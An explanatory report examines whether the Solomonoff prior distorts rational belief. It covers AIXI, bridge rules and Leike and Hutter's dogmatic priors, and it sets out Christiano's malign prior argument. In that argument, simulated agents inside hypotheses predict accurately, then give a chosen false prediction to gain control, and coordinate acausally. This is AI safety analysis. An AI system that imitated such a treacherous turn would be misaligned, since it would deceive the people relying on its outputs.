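# Whether the Solomonoff prior is a distorted model of rational belief

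## What the Solomonoff prior is and why it is used as a model of rational belief

The Solomonoff prior, also called the universal prior or the universal distribution, assigns probabilities to hypotheses before any evidence has come in. Ray Solomonoff proposed it in 1964. It treats every computer program as a hypothesis about where the data come from, and each extra bit of program length halves the hypothesis's weight.

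Theorists of artificial intelligence have used the Solomonoff prior as the belief system of their idealised agents. In 2016 the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that, as a result, some of the programs that predict well might contain agents with their own aims, who could use the predictions to influence whoever relies on them. Some people who have taken up the argument see the fault in the prior, and others see it in any agent that reasons from its own stream of observations. Still others think that the resulting beliefs would be strange but correct, or that the argument fails.

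### The problem of the priors

Under Bayes's rule, a reasoner responds to new evidence by multiplying the odds between two hypotheses by the ratio of the evidence's probabilities under each. The reasoner must start with some probabilities, called a prior, which the rule does not supply. According to Sterkenburg's *Solomonoff induction* (2026), Bayesian philosophers usually hold that rationality requires coherent degrees of belief and revision by the rule but leaves the choice of prior open. On that view, every prior carries assumptions that suit some circumstances and fail in others, so no prior is universal.

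Giving every hypothesis the same probability does not settle what to believe, because the result depends on how the possibilities are divided. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) illustrates this with an urn from which someone draws 1,000 balls, each black or white. Spreading belief evenly over the number of black balls gives every count from 0 to 1,000 a probability of about one in a thousand. Spreading it evenly over the possible sequences of draws instead puts nearly all the probability on counts close to 500, because vastly more sequences contain about 500 black balls than contain almost none. With infinitely many hypotheses, equal probabilities are impossible, since any positive share would add up to more than one.

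### Solomonoff's answer

Take a universal machine, meaning a computer with unlimited memory that can run any program, and feed it coin flips in place of a program. Most random inputs produce nothing of interest. Some happen to be working programs, and a particular program of ℓ bits turns up with probability 2^(−ℓ). The Solomonoff probability of a string of data x is the probability that the machine, running on random input, prints something that begins with x:

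M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), summed over all minimal programs p whose output begins with x.

"Minimal" means that the program no longer prints x if any bits are removed from its end. Without this condition, the sum would count the same program repeatedly, with different irrelevant bits added to its end.

The probability that the next bit is 0, given the data 0101, is M(01010) / M(0101). Both values are sums of infinitely many terms, but a toy machine with only three relevant programs, whose lengths are invented here, shows how the calculation works.

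| Program | Bits needed to print 0101 | Weight, in units of 2^(−15) | Weight on next bit 0 | Weight on next bit 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat 01 forever | 10 | 32 | 32 | 0 |
| Copy the rest of the input to the output | 12 (8 for the instruction, 4 for the data) | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Print 0101, then 1s forever | 15 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | | 41 | 36 | 5 |

The copying program represents the hypothesis that the data are noise, because it takes every new bit from the random input. The probability that the next bit is 0 is 36/41, or about 88 percent. If it is 0, the third program is ruled out, the copying program loses half its weight, and the probability that a 1 follows is 34/36, or about 94 percent. Each bit that fits the simple pattern increases that pattern's weight relative to the noise hypothesis.

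The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that prints x and stops. Rathmanner and Hutter compare a thousand 9s in a row, which a one-line loop can print, with a random thousand-digit number, which a program can hardly print without containing all its digits. The idea also applies to hypotheses that involve chance. One can list every computable probability distribution ν over data, weight each by 2^(−K(ν)), and average their predictions. This gives the same M up to a constant factor, so a "hypothesis" can be either a program that prints one definite sequence or a program that computes probabilities.

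Nobody can calculate M exactly, because there is no general method for determining which programs will eventually print x and which will run forever without doing so. Running more programs for longer gives estimates that approach the true value from below, but there is no way to know how far off they still are.

### From bits to odds

Two hypotheses whose programs differ in length by n bits start at odds of 2^n to 1 in favor of the shorter program. A difference of 10 bits gives odds of 1,024 to 1, 20 bits about a million to 1, and 30 bits about a billion to 1.

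Evidence can also be measured in bits. If one hypothesis assigns probability 1 to an observed bit and its rival assigns it 1/2, the odds double in favour of the first, a gain of one bit. A hypothesis that starts thirty bits behind therefore draws level after thirty such observations. If two hypotheses assign the same probabilities to everything observed, the odds between them remain those set by their program lengths, however much data comes in.

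### The invariance theorem and the error bound

Program length depends on the machine that runs the program. The invariance theorem limits this dependence. For any two universal machines U and V there is a constant c, the length of a program that makes U imitate V, such that

K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c for every string x.

The constant does not grow with the data, so the two machines assign nearly the same complexity per bit to long strings. But the constant can be large. If the imitating program is 1,000 bits long, the theorem allows a hypothesis's weights on the two machines to differ by a factor of 2^1000. Rathmanner and Hutter assume that natural machines have short interpreters for one another, while critics argue that the choice of machine is still arbitrary.

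The main argument for the prior is a bound on its errors, measured by log loss. The loss on one prediction is −log₂ of the probability that the predictor gave to what actually happened, so an outcome given probability 1/2 adds one bit and an outcome given 1/1,024 adds ten. If the data come from a source with a K-bit program, the Solomonoff predictor's total expected log loss over an unlimited future is at most about K bits more than that of someone who knew the source. When the source is deterministic, someone who knew it would have no loss, so the predictor's total loss is at most about K bits. In that case, if K is 1,000, the predictor can give the actual outcome a probability of 1/1,024 or less at most about 100 times. How far this bound protects against the hypotheses that Christiano had in mind is in dispute.

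Past data can tighten the bound on future errors. Rathmanner and Hutter imagine a sequence that repeats a single image with a complexity of about a million bits. At first, the bound is on that scale. After the image has appeared once, the bound on future errors is tiny, because a program that can read the image from the past data needs only an instruction to repeat it.

When applied to a source of data, the bound assumes that the problem is realisable, meaning that the true world is among the hypotheses the learner can represent. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, makes this assumption by taking the data to come from an unknown source in a known, countable class. For Solomonoff's class, the assumption is that some program, perhaps with access to random bits, generates the data. Rathmanner and Hutter think this assumption is weak, since the physical laws we know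 of can be computed. Sterkenburg points out that it is still an assumption about nature, and a hard one to evaluate. A related guarantee does not need this assumption. On any sequence, the predictor's total log loss exceeds that of any rival method with a K-bit program by at most about K bits.

A predictor that learns every computable pattern cannot itself be a program. Sterkenburg gives a short version of an argument for this by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any computable predictor, one can write a program that runs it and at each step prints a bit that the predictor gave a probability of at most one half. The resulting sequence is computable, but the predictor never learns it.

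### AIXI, an agent outside its world

Marcus Hutter combined the Solomonoff prior, which by itself only gives predictions, with decision theory to obtain AIXI, an idealised agent that chooses actions. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) describes AIXI as operating in cycles. In each cycle, it takes an action, then receives an observation, such as a camera image, and a numerical reward. To choose an action, it keeps every program that would have produced its past observations and rewards when given its past actions, and weights each by 2^(−length). For every possible plan, including plans whose actions depend on later observations, it averages the total reward over the weighted programs. It then takes the first action of the plan with the highest average and repeats the process.

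Part of Hutter's case for AIXI is that it leaves little unspecified. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), he contrasts it with Bayesian statistics, where someone still has to choose the prior, and describes AIXI as more a formal definition than an algorithm. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) explain in *From AGI to ASI* that AIXI does not earn the highest reward in every environment, but no other agent earns a higher average reward when environments are weighted by the universal prior. The prior therefore supplies both the agent's initial beliefs and the weights used to judge it optimal.

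AIXI is called a Cartesian agent, after Descartes's division of mind from matter. Its hypotheses are about its own stream of observations and actions, as if it stood outside the world. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) locates the dualism in AIXI's policy, the rule by which it responds to what it observes. The environment can change AIXI's observations but not its policy, whereas a physical robot's environment can change both. *Embedded Agency* (2019) contrasts "dualistic" agents with real ones, which are smaller than their world and made of the same kind of parts.

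Realisability also fails, because AIXI's hypotheses are all computable programs and AIXI itself is not computable. It therefore cannot consider a world that contains itself or a second AIXI. Genewein and colleagues report recent progress on both problems. This work, which includes *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), widens the class of environments to include other universal agents.

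### Bridge rules

A Cartesian agent has to predict bits, and a theory of physics does not by itself yield those bits. Suppose a robot's only sense is a camera, and it has found the exact laws and starting state of its world. A program that runs these laws computes the position of every particle at every moment, but the robot's data are pixel values. To predict them, the program also needs a part that finds the camera in the simulated world, reads the charge on each cell of its sensor, and outputs the values in the right order.

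That further part, called the bridge rule, specifies which events in the described world are the agent's observations. A second robot across the room can have exactly the same physics in its hypothesis as the first robot and still need a different bridge rule. No designer has to write a bridge rule into AIXI, because any program that predicts the camera's output by simulating the whole room must contain one in some form. Otherwise it would print the wrong output.

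Bridge rules add bits to a hypothesis, like any other code. If the shortest way to single out the robot's camera were to give its number in a list of 2^30 similar cameras, the number alone would add 30 bits and divide the hypothesis's weight by about a billion.

### Three meanings of "model of rational belief"

Solomonoff called his probability a "gold standard" for systems that learn from data, an ideal to approximate. Rathmanner and Hutter compare it to playing perfect chess by searching every possible continuation. No computer can do this, but chess programs play well by searching only some of the continuations. If the prior is an ideal in this sense, a flaw in its predictions is serious, because better approximations might reproduce the flaw more closely. Sterkenburg doubts that the ideal gives much guidance, because its distinguishing property is that it learns every computable pattern,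 and no computable approximation has that property. An engineer also can't use the theory to determine which approximation will do better in the short run. These objections count heavily against the prior as practical advice, but less against using it to ask what a reasoner with unlimited computation ought to conclude.

A different claim is that the prior describes how capable reasoners actually behave. Genewein and colleagues suggest that training a very large model to predict internet text approximates universal compression with limited resources, but they add that the arguments connecting this theory to current systems are incomplete and inconclusive. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) draws on earlier work in which a trained sequence predictor behaves as a Bayesian mixture, shifting weight among possible sources as it processes the sequence. Some experimental evidence supports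 a preference for simplicity. Sterkenburg discusses work by Mingard and colleagues, who set the parameters of neural networks at random and found that functions with short compressed descriptions came up far more often than those with longer ones.

Sterkenburg replies that any computable method approximates the Solomonoff prior, given a suitable choice of machine and limits on computation. Calling a system an approximation of the prior therefore rules out nothing about its behaviour. Anyone who argues that real systems inherit a particular fault of the prior needs evidence about those systems' biases.

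The prior can also serve as a tool for proving theorems. This use requires exact definitions, but it doesn't require anyone to believe that a reasoner does or should resemble AIXI, and negative results about AIXI are as useful as positive ones. Leike proves that an unlucky or adversarial choice of prior makes AIXI misbehave drastically. Under one such prior, the "dogmatic prior", the agent strongly believes that any departure from some fixed policy will bring zero reward forever after. It can then keep following the policy and never gather the evidence that would correct this belief. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* applies the same method to the Cartesian assumption. It extends the universal distribution to cover the agent's own actions as well as its observations, and proves both positive and negative results about the resulting agent.

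## The argument that hypotheses containing agents could control the predictions

Leike's agent misbehaves because someone gave it a bad prior, but Paul Christiano's argument concerns the Solomonoff prior on an ordinary universal machine. His 2016 blog post *What does the universal prior actually look like?* describes an AI that conditions the prior on a sequence of bits from a camera, and people use its predictions to make economically important decisions. Christiano argued that much of the weight behind those predictions could lie with programs that simulate another universe. The inhabitants of that universe, whom this report calls simulators, would have worked out what the camera is likely to record and made part of their own world produce the same bits.

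Readers found the post hard to follow, and several people restated it. LessWrong's *Malign Prior Arguments*, an index of the forum's debate, lists a 2018 clarification by Vlad Mikulik and a longer exposition, Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020). The core argument has one premise. For some sequences, a program that simulates a reasoner who decides to produce the sequence is shorter than the intended hypothesis, which describes the real world and where in it the data arise. If so, the prior gives the program with the reasoner more weight.

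### A shorter program by a roundabout route

To show how this could happen, Xu invents a programming language called python^10. It is the same as Python, except that a letter or digit outside quoted text counts only if it is typed ten times in a row. Printing "Hello, world!" directly takes 67 characters, because each letter of the command "print" must be typed ten times. But Python has a command, "exec", that runs quoted text as a program. Typing "exec" the long way and putting the normal Python program inside the quotation marks takes 66 characters. The saving grows with the length of the program, so nearly every shortest program in python^10 is ordinary Python wrapped in "exec". If python^10 had a security feature that Python lacked, those programs would bypass it.

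Xu then considers a predictor of what a person will type next. A program could simulate the person and the room, the whole Earth, or the whole universe from its beginning. It could also simulate a different universe, in which someone has a reason to simulate ours, and print what the person types in that simulation. The Solomonoff prior ignores running time, so simulating a universe can count as simpler than simulating a room, whose contents take many bits to describe. Most of the bits are then needed to locate the person's keyboard. If the other universe has simpler laws than ours, running it could be the equivalent of "exec".

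### Simple universes and their inhabitants

Very short programs can produce complicated worlds. Xu's example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. A cell's next state depends only on its present state and how many of its eight neighbours are on. Christiano expected that Turing machines with only two to four internal states could probably run universes rich enough for life. Xu adds that evolution is a simple regularity that should appear in many lawful universes, and that agents with preferences tend to gather resources. The prior sets no limit on time, and given enough of it, these agents would control much of their world. Nobody has demonstrated this for any very short program, so this step of the argument is supported only by its plausibility.

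If these agents study physics and find that their laws are simple, they can infer that a short program computes their universe and that the output of such a program has some weight in the Solomonoff prior. Christiano later illustrated this with a story about a civilisation that finds its physics to be equivalent to a Turing machine with 22 states. It has simulated enormous numbers of other civilisations and knows that perhaps one in a million defines its universal prior with something like Turing machines. Because its members do not think of Turing machines as a natural basis for reality, they take the match as a clue, though not a decisive one, that they may exist inside someone's reasoning about such a prior. They devote a tiny fraction of their resources to that possibility.

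Agents inside a hypothesis could have moral or selfish reasons for caring about the predictions. Cole Wyeth's *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025) gives a short version of the argument with two universes. Someone in Predictoria uses the prior, and the civilisation in Adversaria wants to influence Predictoria, perhaps because it cares about all computable universes. This influence is "acausal", meaning that no signal passes from one universe to the other. Anyone in Predictoria who calculates the prior's predictions has to account for the output of Adversaria's program, which Adversaria's inhabitants can affect. Wyeth still has many reservations about whether the argument works.

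### Output channels

To print anything, a program that simulates a universe also needs an output channel, the place and times in the simulated world from which the program reads the bits it outputs. In Xu's example, a program simulates our own universe and, every hour from the year 2100, prints 1 if there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon and 0 if there is not. People could choose what that program prints by moving iron.

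The Moon program is too complicated to have much weight, so simulators would look for simpler channels. In the Game of Life, a program might read, at regular intervals, a cell that was on at the start and print its value unchanged. Each combination of a universe and a channel is a separate program, and the simulators cannot see which of them anyone is considering. They also never learn whether their efforts have worked, but they can send messages through many of the simplest channels at once. Because the simplest channels carry most of the weight, a few small regions of their universe might give them most of their available influence.

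One difficulty is that the simplest channels start at the first moment of the simulated universe, long before anyone lives there. Xu repeats Christiano's reply that the intended hypothesis has the same problem, because its program must start reading when someone switches the camera on, billions of years into the simulation. Large numbers can also have short descriptions, so a program might be able to specify a late start time briefly. Or it might start reading only after some unusual pattern appears at a given spot, which would give the inhabitants as long as they liked to prepare. Other channels might change too quickly for the inhabitants to keep up. They could then calculate the whole message in advance and broadcast it later, or, if their physics forbids that, use the simplest channel they can control.

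Christiano accepts that simulators could control only a tiny fraction of all possible channels. But he thinks a far smaller fraction read the data of one particular camera on Earth, because whoever built the camera was not trying to make it easy to read from outside the universe. Critics reply that the simulators would know too little about the channel to benefit from trying.

### Choosing whom to predict for

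No predictor can do well on every possible sequence, so simulators have to decide which ones to predict well. Suppose they have a list of N users of the prior and choose one at random, or send each user's data through a different channel. If they treat the users equally, each gets 1/N of the simulators' weight, equivalent to adding log₂ N bits to the program. Halving the list doubles the weight for each remaining user.

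The simulators can shorten the list a great deal by leaving out lifeless universes and data that nobody uses, because predicting well is useful to them only where someone will act on the prediction. Christiano describes the strategy in a passage of his post that the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist quotes in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* (2024). The simulators search the universes they care about for places where someone is using the prior to make important decisions. They favour places where the user's version of the prior gives a lot of weight to the simulators' own universe. They then divide their effort according to each place's importance and their leverage there, and work out what the user will observe, probably by running simulations.

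The advantage they gain this way is called the anthropic update. Part of it comes from the choice of machine. Program length depends on the machine, so simulators can ignore users whose machine makes the simulators' universe complicated. Xu suggests that this leaves between one universe in a million and one in a billion, which would multiply the weight available for each remaining target by a million to a billion. Xu then supposes that perhaps one decision in 1,000 is important, which would multiply the weight by another 1,000. Together these factors, which Xu presents as guesses, are worth about 30 to 40 bits.

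Christiano also gave a more general argument that the simulators' share would grow as data came in. Let q be the mixture of all sequences that people feed into the prior for important decisions, weighted by importance. On average across those decisions, no method of prediction has a lower log loss than q. Simulators who reproduced q would therefore expect to gain share from their rivals, or at least not lose any. This holds only on average, so they might do badly for a user whose data are unusual.

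A program without agents could in principle make the same update if it contained an instruction to look for sequences that people use for important decisions, but its code would have to define "important" and describe the prior. A program containing simulators needs no code for either, because the simulators work both out themselves. Critics doubt that this makes the program with simulators shorter.

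Working out who uses the prior would take a great deal of computation, which the simulators might prefer to use for other things they value. Xu answers that the amount of computation needed is relatively fixed while the number of universes to influence is large, and that some civilisations would have far more computing power than others. nostalgebraist raises the more basic objection that simulators in a computable universe cannot calculate the prior exactly, so it is unclear how they could reason about it well enough to steer it.

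Xu also considers a defence in which users let very precise details of their history determine which universal machine they use. Simulators without enough computing power to reproduce that history would not know which machine to plan for, and so would lose the advantage of concentrating on one machine. The defence fails if simulating the history takes little computation in some universes, or if simulators in different universes coordinate to cover all the machines.

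### Why the betrayal adds no program length

For a long time, the simulators do best by predicting accurately, since any error reduces their hypothesis's weight. They have a reason to give a false prediction once the user relies on it in a way that could get the simulators something they want. Xu's example, which he calls contrived, is a user who uses the prior to decide what program to write and run next. The simulators could answer with a program that serves their values, or even one that contains the simulators themselves, which would let them enter the user's universe. Christiano suspected that some simulators would predict accurately forever, but that most would have some agenda.

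One possible objection is that a hypothesis containing agents who manipulate the predictions must be more complicated than one that only predicts well. A program that copies a good predictor for the first million bits and then prints something false needs extra code to specify when to switch and what to print, so the prior would give it less weight than the good predictor alone.

Xu replies that a malign hypothesis contains no such code, because its program consists of the laws and starting state of a universe and an output channel. The simulators arise when the program runs, and they decide when to stop predicting accurately. The same program produces both the accurate predictions and the false one, so the betrayal needs no additional bits. The user also cannot use a record of accurate predictions to distinguish a malign hypothesis from the intended one, because both make the same predictions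 until the simulators betray the user.

The hypothesis may still lose some weight if only some civilisations would behave in this way. Christiano counts this loss in bits too. If a simulated civilisation has a 1 in 1,000 chance of adopting the strategy, this is equivalent to making the hypothesis about 10 bits longer. A 1 percent chance is equivalent to adding about 7 bits.

### Xu's estimates of length

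Xu uses the Game of Life to estimate how long a malign hypothesis would be. Programmers who compete to write very short code have produced versions of 6, 32, 39 and 96 bytes in different languages. Xu takes the shortest, reasoning that simulators will concentrate on users whose machine makes their universe simple. Xu allows 8 bytes for a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life, an 8-by-8 block of cells, and 2 bytes for a rule that reads one cell at long intervals. The total is about 16 bytes, or 128 bits, and Xu gives 10 to 1,000 bytes as a reasonable range.

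The size of the starting pattern is the least certain of these figures. Xu cites a pattern of 10 cells that grows forever and one of 12 cells that copies itself in a variant of the game, though neither is close to intelligent. An 8-by-8 block has 2^64 possible patterns, and the estimate assumes that at least one of them eventually produces minds.

Xu compares this length with the data a user would have before making an important decision. Those data would have to show that the user lives in a universe with observers, that they are using the Solomonoff prior on a particular machine, and that the decision matters. Xu estimates the data at a megabyte or more, and concludes that any program not yet ruled out will be at least a million bytes long. If 1,000 bytes are enough to specify a universe with agents, nearly all of that length is left to specify simulators who want to influence this particular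 decision.

Commenters have objected that this compares the malign hypothesis with the wrong alternative. The intended hypothesis also calculates the data instead of storing them, using physical laws and a bridge rule, so it could be far shorter than a megabyte. If some of the data are truly random, they reduce the weight of both hypotheses equally, provided that the simulators work out the right probabilities. A megabyte of evidence therefore rules out crude hypotheses but does not favour simulators over the intended hypothesis. Xu accepts the underlying principle elsewhere in the post, writing that the simulators' universe has to be simple only relative to other programs that predict equally well.

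### A comparison in invented numbers

The figures in this table are invented to illustrate the comparison. In both versions, the malign hypothesis has so far predicted everything as well as the intended one, so the odds between them depend only on their lengths.

| Part of the hypothesis | Intended (bits) | Malign, easy target (bits) | Malign, hard target (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laws and starting state of the universe | 400 | 350 | 350 |
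| Bridge rule | 300 | none | none |
| Output channel | none | 60 | 60 |
| Singling out the target | none | 200 | 320 |
| Total | 700 | 610 | 730 |
| Compared with the intended hypothesis | | 90 bits ahead | 30 bits behind |

The malign hypothesis is 90 bits shorter with the easy target, so the odds are about 10^27 to 1 in its favour. With the hard target, the odds are about a billion to 1 in favour of the intended hypothesis.

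The bits for singling out the target must specify both the user's universe and the camera within it. Suppose that describing a universe with life takes at least 350 bits. The simulators consider only universes with life, so picking out the user's universe might take just the remaining 50 of its 400 bits. That leaves 150 bits for the camera in the easy case, compared with 300 in the bridge rule. The simulators save these 150 bits by considering only places where someone uses the prior for an important decision. After subtracting 60 bits for the output channel, the malign hypothesis is 90 bits ahead.

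In the hard case, the same restriction saves only 30 bits on the camera, which is less than the 60 bits the channel needs. Thirty bits is also the lower end of Xu's estimate for the anthropic update. But Xu allows only 2 bytes, or 16 bits, for the rule that reads out the data. With 16 bits in place of 60, a saving of 30 bits would put the malign hypothesis 14 bits ahead, so small changes to numbers that nobody can measure are enough to reverse the result.

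If the malign hypothesis is 90 bits ahead and the simulators falsify a single bit, the predictor gives the true value a probability of about 2^(−90). Observing the true value refutes the malign hypothesis, and the intended one then dominates the predictions unless other malign hypotheses remain. The predictor's log loss on that bit is about 90, well below the error bound's total of about 700, so the bound does not rule out one very confident mistake at a moment the simulators have chosen.

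### Simulators with different aims

Many civilisations might try to influence the same decision, and they would not all want the same thing. If as many pushed one way as the other, their efforts would cancel out. Civilisations that expected this would have no reason to try.

Xu gives two reasons to doubt that the efforts would cancel. One is that weight falls so quickly with program length that a single simple universe might dominate any given version of the prior. We don't know whether one universe usually dominates in this way, and there could be many others with programs of nearly equal length. The other reason is that civilisations with different values will care about different decisions, so perhaps only a few of those simple enough to matter would compete over any particular decision.

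Evenly matched civilisations might still share influence over the predictions. Xu imagines 100 universes with equal influence and conflicting aims, each of which tries to affect a given decision with a probability of 1 percent. Each then expects about a hundredth of the resources at stake, which could be worthwhile if those resources are vast. They cannot communicate or punish cheating, but Xu thinks they would cooperate anyway, for the reasons behind functional decision theory. Under that theory, an agent should take into account that others who reason the same way will make the same choice. They might also form coalitions through acausal trade, in which each side does what the other would want because it predicts that the other will do the same. Christiano likewise thought it reasonably likely that simulators would strike bargains early in their history, to avoid wasting resources on competition.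 Anyone using the prior would then face a coalition that had already agreed on what to make the prior predict.

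## The view that the prior itself distorts belief

A reader who finds bargaining simulators absurd may doubt the prior that gives them so much weight. In *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, Xu calls the prior "very strange" and its notion of simplicity "unintuitive", and adds that the problem might not matter in the real world because the prior is so difficult to compute. These remarks suggest that the prior is a poor model of rational belief, and that a better one would give malign hypotheses little weight. Philosophers have other objections to the prior that don't involve simulators but could support the same conclusion.

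### Short programs that run for a long time

Xu points out that the prior ignores running time, so a program that repeats a step more times can count as simpler if the larger number is easier to write down. For example, a programmer can write a loop that runs 10^100 times using "10**100" for the count, which is seven characters, or 56 bits. If another loop runs a 40-digit number of times and the digits follow no pattern, its count takes about 133 bits even in a compact code. The first loop runs at least 10^60 times as long, yet its description is 77 bits shorter, so its prior probability is about 10^23 times as high.

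The Solomonoff prior penalizes a program for its length but not its running time, so a short program that runs a whole universe can also get a high weight. Simulators in that universe would need an immense amount of time to evolve, learn their physics and work out what people in other universes will observe. In everyday reasoning, an explanation of a camera image that required all this would seem extravagant.

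Defenders of the prior can reply that the truth of a hypothesis doesn't depend on how much computation it takes to work out its consequences. Our universe seems to have fairly compact laws and a history of almost 14 billion years, so a rule that made long histories very improbable would count against modern cosmology. Ignoring running time therefore isn't obviously a mistake for a reasoner with unlimited computation. The objection is stronger when the prior is used as a model of reasoners with limited computation.

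If the prior is at fault, people could refuse to base decisions on it. Xu considers what would happen if civilisations in other universes reasoned the same way. Nobody would use the prior, so simulators would gain nothing by influencing it. This argument would fail if some civilisations never noticed the danger, or if one had so much computing power that it began acting on a close approximation as soon as someone there thought of the prior.

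### The choice of machine

The weights also depend on the machine that runs the programs. In *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, Neth (2022) asks what to predict after a string of ten zeros. In Python, two short lines print zeros forever, while printing ten zeros and then ones takes a counter and several more lines. But someone could design a universal machine on which "ten zeros, then ones" is a basic instruction. On that machine, printing endless zeros takes a longer program, and Solomonoff prediction could favor a 1 next.

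Neth compares this with a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. An emerald is "grue" if someone has already observed it and it is green, or if nobody has observed it yet and it is blue. Every emerald observed so far is both green and grue, but if all emeralds are grue, the next one will be blue. "All emeralds are green" is the simpler hypothesis only in a language that has a basic word for green and none for grue. Neth argues that without a reason to prefer one machine over another, the prior gives no reason to expect the next emerald to be green.

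The invariance theorem doesn't determine which machine someone should use when deciding what to believe now, because they have a fixed amount of data. Sterkenburg grants that if someone fixes two machines and then lets the data grow, the complexity per bit on the two machines converges. But if the data come first and someone then chooses the machines, the difference in complexity can be any size.

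Attempts to identify a natural machine have failed so far. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) describes one by Markus Müller, who treated one machine as more likely to simulate another when the program needed to do so is short. He looked for a distribution over machines that this process would leave unchanged, but none exists. Another option is to require that the chosen machine and a reference machine have short programs for simulating each other, but then someone has to choose the reference machine. *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* raises the possibility that complexity is subjective.

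### What a bad machine does to an agent

A badly chosen machine does limited damage to a predictor, because changing the machine changes the bound on the predictor's errors only by a constant. Leike and Hutter show that AIXI has no similar protection.

One of Leike and Hutter's examples, the "indifference prior", concerns an AIXI agent that maximizes reward over only its first m steps. They build a machine on which every program begins with m extra bits. Each bit determines whether the machine reverses one of the agent's actions before passing it to the environment. Averaged over all possible settings of these bits, every plan has the same expected reward, so AIXI's actions depend entirely on how it breaks ties. Leike and Hutter regard this machine as unnatural because it has no programs of m bits or fewer.

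The dogmatic prior, which deters an agent from departing from a fixed policy, needs a less peculiar machine. Leike and Hutter give half the weight to an environment that behaves as an ordinary universal prior predicts while the agent follows the policy, but never pays reward again once the agent departs from it. The ordinary prior keeps a small weight of ε/2. While the agent follows the policy, both components make identical predictions, so no evidence changes the odds between them. The agent keeps following the policy as long as it expects the policy to earn more than a fraction ε of the maximum reward.

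Suppose the agent gets a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly, and the policy gets every third bit right. An AIXI with this prior keeps to the policy and does worse than random guessing, which gets half the bits right. A pure predictor would recover, because the next bit arrives whatever it predicts and it expects no punishment for its guesses. An AIXI that cares only about the next reward also avoids the problem, since it ignores later punishment. Deliberate exploration can also overcome a bad prior, but Leike and Hutter note that the agent would have to take actions it considers very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

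A short translation between machines does not guarantee safety either. If ε is one in a thousand, ordinary programs need only about 10 extra bits to run on the dogmatic machine. The result also weakens the claim that AIXI earns the highest average reward, because that average is weighted by AIXI's own prior. For any computable policy, even doing nothing, some machine's weights make that policy nearly optimal. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a theory of intelligence relative to a choice of machine.

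A dogmatic environment and a malign hypothesis can each match a rival's predictions exactly until some later event, so earlier evidence can't distinguish either one from its rival. But Leike and Hutter deliberately build the threat into the prior, while Christiano's argument concerns machines that nobody has tampered with. Leike and Hutter's theorem proves that including every computable hypothesis does not by itself make an agent safe, but it doesn't establish whether an ordinary machine's prior gives much weight to anything harmful.

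### Neth's dilemma

Critics object that the prior is uncomputable and that it depends on an arbitrary choice of machine. Defenders answer that a computer can approximate the prior, for example by ending the search for short programs after a fixed time, and that all Solomonoff priors converge as data accumulate. Neth grants both answers for the sake of argument and shows that they conflict.

The claim about convergence relies on a 1962 theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins. Suppose that every event with positive probability under prior A also has positive probability under prior B. Then, with probability 1 according to A, the largest disagreement between A and B shrinks to zero as both are updated on the same data. Any two Solomonoff priors meet this condition because their machines can simulate each other, which ensures that each prior gives every string at least some fixed fraction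 of the probability the other gives it.

Computable approximations need not meet the condition. Putnam's argument shows that every computable prior gives probability zero to some computable sequence, and another computable prior may give that same sequence a positive probability. Neth's example is a prior that treats every bit as a fair coin flip, and so gives an endless run of zeros probability zero. Even after a million zeros, it gives another zero a probability of one half. A different prior could give the endless run of zeros probability one from the start. Two people who held these priors could see zeros forever without coming any closer to agreement.

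Neth also uses Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart's result that any prior failing the Blackwell–Dubins condition must give some probability to shared evidence driving the two sides towards maximal disagreement. So if a defender recommends computable approximations, the influence of the original choice of machine may never disappear, and the choice of how to approximate is also arbitrary. A defender who insists on convergence must instead accept that the prior is uncomputable and that no agent can use it.

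Accepting only approximations that agree about which events are possible would solve this problem, but it would require the kind of assumption about the world that Solomonoff's approach was meant to avoid. Every computable prior rules out some computable sequence, so the accepted approximations would all have to rule out some of the same computable sequences.

A defender could also say that the approximations are only tools for reporting one's real beliefs, which are uncomputable. Neth replies that a physical agent can plausibly represent and act on only a computable prior. Sterkenburg, who restates the dilemma in 2026, describes a related difficulty. Approximations to the probability of a whole string improve at every step, but approximations to the next prediction may get worse before they get better. Someone has to decide when to stop and issue the prediction. If a program can make this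 decision, the whole procedure is computable, and Putnam's argument applies to it. If no program can, the method isn't usable in practice.

The dilemma is damaging if the prior is a standard for building real systems. It matters less to someone who only wants to know what a reasoner with unlimited computation should believe, since they can keep convergence and do without approximations. Even then, there is no fixed time by which the reasoner's predictions must converge, so convergence doesn't settle what colour the reasoner should expect the next emerald to be.

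### Occam's razor and the assumption of computability

Supporters often present the Solomonoff prior as a justification of Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer simpler hypotheses. Sterkenburg (2016), in *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor*, restates the argument in Bayesian terms and concludes that it does not justify the razor. He argues that the apparent preference for simplicity is better understood as an assumption of "effectiveness", meaning computability.

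Sterkenburg's 2026 chapter traces the prior's guarantee to the positive weight it gives every hypothesis. If a hypothesis has weight w, the prior gives any data at least w times the probability that the hypothesis gives them, so the predictor's total log loss exceeds the hypothesis's by at most −log₂ w. This reasoning does not require shorter programs to have more weight. One could shuffle the list of hypotheses, then give the first on the new list half the weight, the next a quarter, and so on. The resulting predictor would still learn every computable pattern, although the guaranteed limits on its errors would be looser for some patterns and tighter for others.

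An infinite list of hypotheses forces a general preference for simplicity. The weights cannot add up to more than 1, and only finitely many programs are shorter than any given length, so long programs must on the whole have little weight. But this is also true of the shuffled list, and it doesn't settle whether a particular program of 610 bits should have more weight than one of 700. The argument for malign hypotheses depends on comparisons of this kind.

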